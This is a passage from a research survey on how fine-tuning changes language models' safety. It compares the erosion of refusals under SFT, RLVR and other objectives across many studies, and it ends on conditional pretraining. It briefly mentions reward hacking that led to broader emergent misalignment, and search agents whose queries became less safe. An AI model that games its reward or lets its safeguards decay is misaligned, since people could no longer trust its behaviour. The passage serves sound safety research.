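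Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of responses in which the working correctly identified the danger rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the share with safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. They tested capability with MMLU, a broad exam made up largely of knowledge questions, and the score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. A model could lose much of its ability to solve long mathematics problems without a large drop on MMLU. The largest model with before-and-after scores on such problems is s1.1-32B, which still lost 8.3 points of reasoning accuracy with DGR.

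## How fine-tuning data decides how much safety is lost

Many organisations take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on examples of their own task, as a school might do to get a homework tutor. This can make the model better at the task but worse at refusing. Researchers usually measure safety in this setting by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how many get a harmful answer.

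Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through widely used public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which pair ordinary instructions with answers. Another dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, is about pictures, so they connected Llama to an image encoder before training on it. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

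| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. Openly harmful data did far more damage; 100 examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 91.8%. But a rise from 5.5% to 31.8% is still serious for a customer who only wanted a better assistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern in the newer models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems weakened their refusals, though less than harmful data did.

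Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training, as networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Forgetting is a fault of the training method, but a conflict between the goals might persist under any method. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (the number of examples behind each adjustment of the weights) generally made the Llama model less safe, so the training settings did play a part. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists other explanations from later research, such as a few unusual examples in the data or the shape of the error function around the model's weights, and proposes another, that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that steers the output towards refusal.

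Mixing harmful requests and refusals into the task data reduced harmful answers, but adding more examples did not always reduce them further. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 31.8% of the time after training on Alpaca alone, 21.8% with 250 safety examples added, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the fine-tuning made either model better at any task, so their results show a loss of safety but not a trade-off with performance.

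### When two datasets give different answers to the same prompt

Adding safety examples may reduce capability. Chen and colleagues' upper limit on that loss, $G_f$, depends on the prompts that appear in both datasets. For each of these prompts, it multiplies the penalty strength $\lambda$ by the prompt's share of the safety data and by the divergence between the two datasets' answers.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to help locksmiths. Questions about opening locks make up 20% of its safety data, where nine answers in ten are refusals. The same questions appear in its task data, where nine answers in ten are helpful. The divergence is $0.9 \log 9 - 0.1 \log 9$, or about 1.76. With $\lambda = 0.5$,

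$$G_f \;\le\; 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1.76 = 0.176$$

The shortfall is measured in log probability, so a shortfall of 0.176 means the model assigns the desired answers a probability about 16% lower, on average, than a perfect model would. If lock questions made up only 10% of the safety data, the limit would be 0.088. If 90% of the answers in each dataset were refusals, the limit would be zero, because the answers would no longer conflict.

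The true loss can be much smaller than the limit. If lock questions are also 20% of the task data, and the model can learn any mixture of answers, the best compromise is to refuse about 37% of them, and the shortfall is only 0.037. The limit is useless when the task data contains no refusals, because the divergence is then infinite for any shared prompt that is sometimes refused in the safety data. This is probably the usual situation, since few customers would write refusals into their task data.

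The limit is zero when the datasets share no prompts because a single model can reach the lowest possible error on both. This hybrid model answers every task prompt as in the task data and every other prompt as in the safety data. Training minimizes task error plus $\lambda$ times safety error, so the trained model must match the hybrid's total, which requires matching its error on both datasets. The trained model therefore loses no capability, however large $\lambda$ is.

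The proof works only if a single set of weights fits both datasets at once and training finds those weights. Chen and colleagues state a weaker assumption, that the model can fit each dataset. Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions changed how the models answered quite different requests, which is a reason not to assume that training will find such weights.

Another theorem puts an upper limit on how much safety is lost. Companies seldom publish their alignment data, so a customer usually has to substitute other safety examples. The limit falls as $\lambda$ increases, and rises as the prompts or answers in the substitute examples differ more from those in the original data. The theorem gives no limit when there are no safety examples, as in Qi and colleagues' main experiments.

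The accompanying experiments test the theorems only weakly. Chen and colleagues took Llama-2-7B before any safety training and "aligned" it on Orca, a general set of instructions with answers from GPT-4. They measured safety by the model's error on 20,000 of these examples, so they never tested whether it refused a harmful request. Fine-tuning on code led to the smallest loss of capability. This fits the theory, because code prompts look least like Orca's, but they judged overlap by subject matter, while the theorem is about identical prompts.

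They also tried penalising changes to the weights instead of including safety data. For example, if each unit of distance from the original weights can add at most 0.3 to the safety error, staying within half a unit adds at most 0.15. This method could preserve the model's alignment well, but the model learned less of the new task than it did with safety examples.

### Data that resembles the alignment data

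Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested the role of similarity on real refusals. They could not inspect the data behind commercial models, so they aligned two plain Llama-2 models themselves, training them on 52,000 ordinary conversations and on harmful requests with safe replies. They chose 1,000 or 5,000 of these requests from a pool of 7,774, taking the most similar to a later task, the least similar, or a random selection.

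They then fine-tuned the models on that task, which was either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 messenger conversations with summaries. The table shows the share of the fine-tuned models' answers that a separate model judged harmful.

| Model and number of safety examples | Task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
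| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 13 billion parameters, 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13 billion parameters, 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13 billion parameters, 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 13 billion parameters, 1,000 | SAMSum | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

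The least similar safety data gave the safest model in every row, beating the most similar data by 3 to 10 points. With the least similar data, the smaller model's summaries were as good or better, while the larger model's scored about 2 points lower.

The evidence for a steady effect of similarity is weaker. With Alpaca, random safety data did worse than the most similar data in three of the four comparisons. Also, before any fine-tuning on a task, the larger model trained on 5,000 of the least similar examples already gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained on the most similar examples (10.3% versus 16.7%, averaged over several tasks). So some of the 10-point difference on SAMSum was probably there before fine-tuning.

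The amount of safety data mattered at least as much. With all 7,774 examples, the smaller model gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, both lower than with any of the selected subsets. A developer would do better to use all the safety data than to throw away the part that resembles the task.

Hsiung and colleagues also measured the quality of the models' conversation, which Qi and colleagues did not. When they took the smaller model trained on the full safety data and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, its quality score fell from 6.7 to 6.0 out of 10, and its harmful answers rose from 3.3% to 32.3%. The model got worse on both measures, so this is not a trade-off, and a developer who saw both scores would keep the original model.

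### Similar in what way?

Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity by comparing a model's internal states at the last token of each example's answer. Each state reflects the prompt, the answer and the format together, so their results can't show which of these caused the loss of safety. This matters because different kinds of similarity can have opposite effects.

Fine-tuning examples with prompts similar to those in the alignment data conflict with it only if the answers differ. Training on an answer to a dangerous question makes the model less likely to refuse that question, while training on a refusal should have the opposite effect. The safety examples that Qi and colleagues mixed into Alpaca probably resembled the original alignment data far more than Alpaca did, and they made the model safer. So fine-tuning data does not always do more damage when it is more like the alignment data.

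To separate the effect of answers from that of prompts, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Alpaca as substitute safety data, with the same prompts but answers from different models. The fine-tuned model kept more of its Orca training when the Alpaca answers came from GPT-4, which had also written Orca's answers, so similarity between the two datasets' answers helped in this comparison.

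The format of fine-tuning data seems to affect safety separately from its content. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model, with its full safety data, on 100 harmless list-format examples from Alpaca. The share of its answers that were harmful rose from 3.3% to 69.7%, slightly more than after 100 openly harmful examples (64.0%), although the list prompts had nothing harmful in common with the safety data. The researchers suggest that the model overfits when its new examples are so alike. Another possible explanation is that training on lists makes the model more likely to begin any answer with numbered steps, as harmful instructions tend to.

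Similarity to the model's own writing is a separate factor, and it seems to help. Rewriting safety examples in a reasoning model's own words, as in DGR, preserved more of its reasoning. A customer could try the same with task data, which would keep the prompts and the substance of the answers but change the model's style less. None of the experiments above varies style while holding prompts, answers and format fixed, so they don't show how much style contributes to lost refusals.

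### Keeping only the safest examples

If a small part of the data causes most of the safety loss, a developer could remove that part. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues tried this in *Concept Influence* (2026) on OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, about 2–3% of them toxic. They used its English conversations to turn Qwen2-7B, a pretrained model that was still poor at following instructions, into an assistant.

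They ranked the examples by how much each would contribute to an "evil" trait. The standard tool is an influence function, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. It is slow, because it has to work out how the example would change the weights and how that change would alter the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues also tried a much cheaper method. It starts from a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that goes with evil answers, and gives each example the score

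$$s(x, y) = v \cdot a(x, y)$$

where $a(x,y)$ stands for the model's activations on prompt $x$ and answer $y$. With only two activations and $v = (1, 2)$, an example with activations $(3, 1)$ scores 5 and one with $(2, -1)$ scores 0, so the second is safer. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

Kowal and colleagues trained models on different fractions of the data, each time keeping the examples ranked safest. A language model rated how evil the trained models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100, and a separate test measured how well the trained models followed instructions over several turns.

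| Training data | Evil score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of it | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by the cheap method | 0.8 | 67 |

In general, adding data improved instruction following but raised the evil score. However, the model trained on the safest 5% of the data was as capable as the one trained on all of it, and its evil score was 1.5 points lower. This is a Pareto improvement on these two measures, so most of the apparent loss of safety depended on the choice of data.

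Qwen2-7B had not gone through safety training, so the experiment tests only whether a new assistant picks up a harmful trait, not whether a safe one keeps its refusals. All three evil scores are very low. Less training leaves a model closer to where it started, and that, rather than the ranking, could explain some of the improvement. If 5% of the data is enough to score 67, the instruction test may not measure what the other 95% teaches, such as knowledge of unusual topics.

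The faster method may also fail on other data. In separate experiments, Kowal and colleagues built datasets in which half of the examples were deliberately bad, with flaws such as wrong medical advice or mathematical mistakes. Training on such examples can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The faster method worked well when the bad examples resembled the trait, but it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all when they contained mathematical mistakes. The slower methods were more reliable on those examples.

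### Does fine-tuning always make a model less safe?

Chen and colleagues describe the loss of safety in fine-tuning as inevitable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this claim more widely, with four models and five harmless datasets. A program can check the answers in four of the datasets, so the researchers could see how much of the task each model had learned. These four are GSM8k, Science10k (science problems with worked solutions), BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

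They fine-tuned every model with LoRA for five passes under each of four combinations of settings, and tested safety with 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, judged the answers. For each task, the table shows the share of answers it marked as harmful from the most accurate version of the model.

| Model | Before | GSM8k | Science10k | BoolQ | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
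| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 35.8% |

Fine-tuning on GSM8k or Science10k raised no model's share of harmful answers by as much as 2 percentage points. The smaller Qwen model, which started out much less safe than the others, became far safer after training on ordinary mathematics, and its accuracy on GSM8k rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. Fine-tuning for capability therefore does not always reduce safety.

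The length of training may explain part of the contrast with Qi and colleagues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common, which they could not explain. Accuracy was usually highest at the end of training. Qi and colleagues made only one pass in their main experiments, so they may have measured safety near its lowest point, before a customer with a clear task would have stopped training. The two groups also used different models, training methods and judges, so the length of training is only a possible explanation.

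Researchers can reach different conclusions even with the same model and dataset. *RefusalGuard* describes the loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K as substantial, while the table above shows an increase of 1.8 points. *RefusalGuard* also reports that a modified training method kept much more of the safety, with competitive task accuracy.

### When the judge is wrong

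The large rises in responses marked unsafe after fine-tuning on ARC are misleading. The correct answers in ARC's training data are single letters, and the Qwen models learned this format so thoroughly that they often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. These labels reflect a loss of general ability rather than a loss of safety.

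The problem also occurred with datasets other than ARC and models other than Qwen. In one case, a user claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. The larger Llama model, fine-tuned on BoolQ, replied only "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe. The original model had first refused but then given tips on cleaning the clothes, a reply that was also unsafe and deserved the label more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that a model's replies are coherent before trusting any measure of their safety. They suggest doing this with a score that rises when text is improbable.

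Even coherent replies leave some uncertainty about how much safety was lost. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, which calls for full sentences, and compared Llama Guard with a judge that checks only whether the reply complies with the request. More replies counted as compliant than as harmful, because a model can respond to a harmful request with safe information. For the smallest Llama model, harmful replies became rarer between the first pass and the fifth, while compliant ones became more common.

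A study's choice of harmful requests to test can also reverse its conclusion about safety. After training on GSM8k, the larger Llama model was clearly safer than before on one of the four lists of requests in the test, and less safe on another.

All this affects how we evaluate methods that are supposed to preserve safety. SafeLoRA, one of the best known, finds the direction in which alignment moved a model's weights by subtracting the weights before alignment from the weights after it. Where a change from fine-tuning points too far from this direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the change that lies along it. For instance, if alignment had moved only the first of two weights, SafeLoRA could reduce a change of $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 0)$. The method needs no safety data or further training.

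The performance lost with SafeLoRA depends on which version of the fine-tuned model a developer keeps. On GSM8k, the larger Llama model had 68.5% accuracy and 6.9% harmful answers with ordinary LoRA. The most accurate SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers by more than half, to 3.2%, and still had 67.8% accuracy. The safest version had 2.5% harmful answers but only 49.7% accuracy. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was worse than ordinary LoRA on both measures, with 69.9% accuracy instead of 74.1% and 6.7% harmful answers instead of 3.6%.

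SafeLoRA's most impressive result is on ARC, where it reduced the smaller Qwen model's harmful answers from 48.7% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy by only one point. But the model's replies also became more coherent again, so much of the improvement may come from answers that were easier for the judge to assess rather than from more refusals.

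## How the training algorithm changes what fine-tuning costs

All of these fine-tuning experiments used SFT. Cho and colleagues tested whether RLVR, which rewards a model's own correct attempts, damages safety less.

The study compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they were tuned from. Five were trained on mathematics with RLVR, one (CodeR1) on programming with RLVR, and two (OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B) on worked mathematics solutions with SFT. The safety test had 1,418 requests from five sets: 1,000 varied harmful prompts from BeaverTails, 178 hateful instructions, 100 requests about physical dangers, 100 other harmful questions and 40 prompts on polarising topics such as immigration. One judge model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another classified each answer as harmful or not.

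On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, and SFT raised it by 24.8. The table breaks this down by model, with the five sets weighted by size. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers, before | After | AIME24, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR (GRPO), mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
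| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (GRPO), mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (REINFORCE++), mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR (GRPO), programming | 14.5% | 15.2% | not given | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR (GRPO), mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR (GRPO), mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
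| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 53.3% |

(Cho and colleagues list the REINFORCE++ model under two different starting models. Their safety average fits the one shown here.)

The average for RLVR is misleading. Both models that became safer came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests and so had little safety to lose. The other four became slightly less safe. The 32-billion-parameter model declined most, and its share of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, too large a rise to put down to chance. Cho and colleagues pooled all six models in their statistical test, so the improvement in two hid the decline in the other four. Even so, a rise of 4 points is far smaller than the rises of 15 and 34 points after SFT.

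Cho and colleagues also varied the model size, the task and the algorithm one at a time, and report only slight differences in the 0–4 ratings. The yes-or-no judgments differed more between algorithms. With the same starting model, the judge marked 51% of answers as harmful after GRPO and 39% after REINFORCE++.

The SFT models were trained on different data from the RLVR models, and they improved much more. Of the 30 problems in AIME24, the large RLVR model solved one more than it did before fine-tuning, while s1.1-32B solved 12 more and OpenThinker-32B solved 14 more. A model that changed as little as the large RLVR model might well stay safe under any algorithm. OpenThinker-32B is better than s1.1-32B at both safety and mathematics, but when it is compared with the large RLVR model, neither is better at both.

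### The same tasks for both methods

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a fairer comparison. They used both SFT and reinforcement learning to train Llama and Qwen models on the same three tasks, which were following precise instructions, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. They then measured the gain on the trained task and the average loss on five other tasks, two of which were safety tests. The table shows these gains and losses in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

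| Model | Trained task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | RLVR, gain | RLVR, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
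| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Here the models trained with RLVR learned about as much as those trained with SFT, or more, on most tasks and forgot almost nothing. A lower learning rate made SFT less destructive, but the model then learned less of the task, even with ten passes through the data. The averages mix safety with mathematics and knowledge, so they don't show how much of SFT's damage was to safety.

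Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused little forgetting mainly because the model learned from its own *current* answers. Removing GRPO's usual KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, reduced the gains on most tasks but kept the losses small. SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, which is consistent with the damage BCT did with refusals the model had written itself. Developers can still get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass, SFT reached its usual accuracy on the instruction and knowledge tasks with little or no forgetting.

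### Reweighting solutions by their success

Cho and colleagues' theory suggests why learning from the model's own attempts might preserve safety. They treat each answer to a prompt as following one of a finite number of paths, such as different ways of approaching a problem. Path $r$ gives a correct answer with probability $g(r)$ and a safe one with probability $s(r)$. Training changes how often the model takes each path, but not $g$ or $s$. The argument has three steps:

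1. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. More successful paths become more common.
2. The new chance of a safe answer is therefore the average of $s \cdot w$ over the starting model's paths, divided by the average of $w$.
3. Subtracting the old chance of a safe answer leaves

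$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance on the right is positive if successful paths tend to be safer, negative if they tend to be less safe, and zero if success and safety are independent.

Suppose a model has two equally likely paths, only one of which succeeds, and $\beta = 1$. Training multiplies the successful path's probability by $e$, or about 2.72, and leaves the other's unchanged. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the model takes the successful path 73% of the time and the other 27%. If each path is safe half the time, the chance of a safe answer stays at 50%. But if only the unsuccessful path is safe, the chance of a safe answer falls from 50% to 27%.

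At realistic settings, the KL penalty hardly limits the damage. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the weight of the successful path by about 22,000, and the chance of a safe answer in the second case falls below 0.01%. Cho and colleagues used values of 0.001 and below, which make the penalty even weaker. They also prove an upper limit on the change in safety for any covariance, but in this example the limit rises towards 100 percentage points as $\beta$ shrinks. So if success and safety conflict, only stopping well short of the optimum could preserve much safety.

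The theory does show how RLVR can teach a task with little change to the model. Suppose a model fails half the time, succeeds with one method 30% of the time, and succeeds with another 20% of the time. If training removes only the failures, the model will use the two methods 60% and 40% of the time, in the same proportion as before. SFT on another model's solutions could instead teach it a third method that it had almost never used.

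Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained by SFT, at similar performance on the new task. They argue that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts favours those closest to the starting model in KL divergence, while SFT may end up arbitrarily far away. In their experiments, forgetting depended on this divergence, measured on the new task, but Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in theirs.

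### When success and safety are not independent

Independence is plausible for school mathematics, since a wrong answer to a sum is no more dangerous than a right one, but it implies only that the model stays safe on mathematics problems, where its safety was not in doubt. The safety tests use harmful requests, which the training doesn't include. In theory, the best policy answers them as the model did before training, because no response to them earns a reward. But the theory, like Chen, Shen and colleagues' result on datasets with no prompts in common, doesn't account for how training on some prompts changes the answers to others, so it can't explain why the 32-billion-parameter model became less safe.

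Safety and performance are not independent when breaking a rule raises the reward, as when a program passes its tests by cheating. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up on that result outside a company's production training.

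Reinforcement learning can also weaken safety when every training question is harmless. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Afterwards the models still refused harmful requests about as strongly as before, often turning them into harmless searches. But when the researchers led the models to search before they could refuse, their searches were up to about 69% less safe than those of the original models. The safety of these searches fell during training as accuracy on the factual questions rose.

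Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in search safety to a reward that favours queries that closely repeat the question. Such queries are successful and safe for factual questions, so safety and performance did not conflict in the training data. When a request is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful search. The algorithm also mattered, since GRPO reduced search safety more than PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm.

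Yang and colleagues showed that changing the reward could avoid the loss. They identified a direction in the models' internal activations associated with harmful searches, and lowered the reward for queries that moved in that direction. Within 200 training steps, this restored search safety to its original level without reducing accuracy, and it needed only 0.3% more computation.

### Six training objectives

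Developers can also change the objective of fine-tuning without using RLVR. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared SFT with five alternatives:

- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- *Odds ratio preference optimisation* (ORPO) adds a similar comparison to ordinary SFT.
- *KL-regularised fine-tuning* adds a KL penalty to SFT.
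- *Conditional fine-tuning* puts a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", before each prompt.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will confine such behaviour to prompts that ask for it.

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six training objectives, using LoRA with the same settings for each. They trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and measured how often five standard attacks got harmful answers. With Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K, the choice of objective hardly affected safety after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the results diverged sharply. Models trained with SFT became vulnerable fastest, and those trained with DPO followed a similar course. Across five models, the results at 25,000 tokens depended mainly on which model was trained,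 but by 400,000 tokens, models trained with the same objective had begun to show similar results.

Some of the safer objectives also reduced performance. After 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, the model trained with ORPO had 60.0% accuracy, and 8.7% of attacks on it succeeded. With inoculation prompting, accuracy was 73.5% and 9.3% of attacks succeeded. ORPO's accuracy was therefore 13.5 percentage points lower, while its attack success rate was only 0.6 points lower.

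The results averaged over all amounts of training are less clear. On GSM8K, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 11.5% with KL-regularised fine-tuning. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that the KL penalty moderated the growth in vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with its having the highest average attack success rate of the six objectives. On the other three datasets, every average lay between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly 2 percentage points. Averaging could hide differences that appear only late in training, but these results give little reason to prefer one objective for every task.

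The six objectives also did not use exactly the same data. DPO and ORPO used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which ordinary SFT does not include, so some of ORPO's advantage may come from the extra information. The pairs alone can't be enough to produce that advantage, because DPO used them too and became almost as vulnerable as SFT.

The ranking of algorithms also depends on which safety property is measured. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions that test for Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting endorsed these traits more often, while those trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. Inoculation prompting, which was the best compromise between accuracy and resistance to attacks, was about as bad as SFT on this measure.

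### A constraint that depends on the risk

A fixed KL penalty restrains a model equally on every example, so a penalty strong enough to block harmful lessons may also slow down useful ones. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the penalty according to how risky each batch of training examples looks. Their loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{task} + \beta_t\,L_{KL}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t$$

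where $L_{task}$ is the ordinary SFT loss, $L_{KL}$ is the divergence from the starting model and $s_t$ is a risk score from 0 to 1. A harmless batch with a score of 0 gives the penalty a weight of 0.1, so the model is free to learn. A score of 0.25 raises the weight to 0.3, and a score of 1 raises it to 0.9. The score comes either from a simple classifier that reads the starting model's activations before it answers, or from another language model that judges the answers.

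The method should help most when a few harmful examples are mixed into harmless data. Goel and colleagues added harmful examples to Alpaca, at 1–9% of the total, and fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to 63–95% of harmful requests after SFT, compared with 1–9% with the adaptive penalty. Performance on ordinary instructions fell slightly, with the models' answers beating a reference answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 71% after SFT.

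When all the data was harmful, adapting the penalty made almost no difference. With a fixed weight of 0.9, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers 9.3% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 6.7%. With the adaptive penalty, the rates were 9.1% and 6.7%. This is expected, because every batch looks risky and the adaptive weight therefore stays near its maximum.

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, which contains no harmful examples.

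| Model | Accuracy, before | SFT | Adaptive | Harmful answers, before | SFT | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% |

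The adaptive penalty beat SFT on both accuracy and safety for all five models. But SFT is a weak baseline here, because it made four of the models worse at the task it was training them on. Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were more accurate and safer before fine-tuning than after either method, so a developer with those models would have done better not to fine-tune them.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from objectives that do not adapt. The GSM8K results give only limited support for this, because a good risk score would stay near zero on harmless data, so the penalty would hardly vary. The researchers also tested constrained SFT, which uses a fixed constraint that mainly protects the first few tokens of each answer. On GSM8K it averaged 72.2% accuracy, the same as the adaptive penalty. An average of 12.0% of its answers were harmful, compared with 9.5% for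 the adaptive penalty and 16.1% for SFT. Most of the improvement over SFT on harmless data therefore came from having any constraint, whether fixed or adaptive.

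## Building safety in during pretraining

The methods described so far for language models begin after pretraining, when a model has already learned from whatever its training text contained, including insults, private addresses and hazardous science. Safety training can then damage other skills, and later fine-tuning can undo it. Developers might avoid some of this damage by introducing safety during pretraining, when the model acquires most of its knowledge. But the model also acquires most of its abilities then, and it could lose some of them if developers change the training text.

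### Labelling good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models from scratch to avoid three kinds of text: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and learned from 3.3 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. They used an automatic scorer in place of human judgement.

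The method that did best overall was *conditional training*, which works like this:

1. The scorer rates every sentence, or every line of code, in the pretraining text.
2. A program puts a "good" label in front of each one that reaches a threshold and a "bad" label in front of the rest.
3. The model trains on the labelled text in the usual way.
4. When people use the model, the software starts its output with the "good" label, so the model continues with the kind of text that followed this label in training.

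An ordinary language model learns a mixture of both kinds of text:

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

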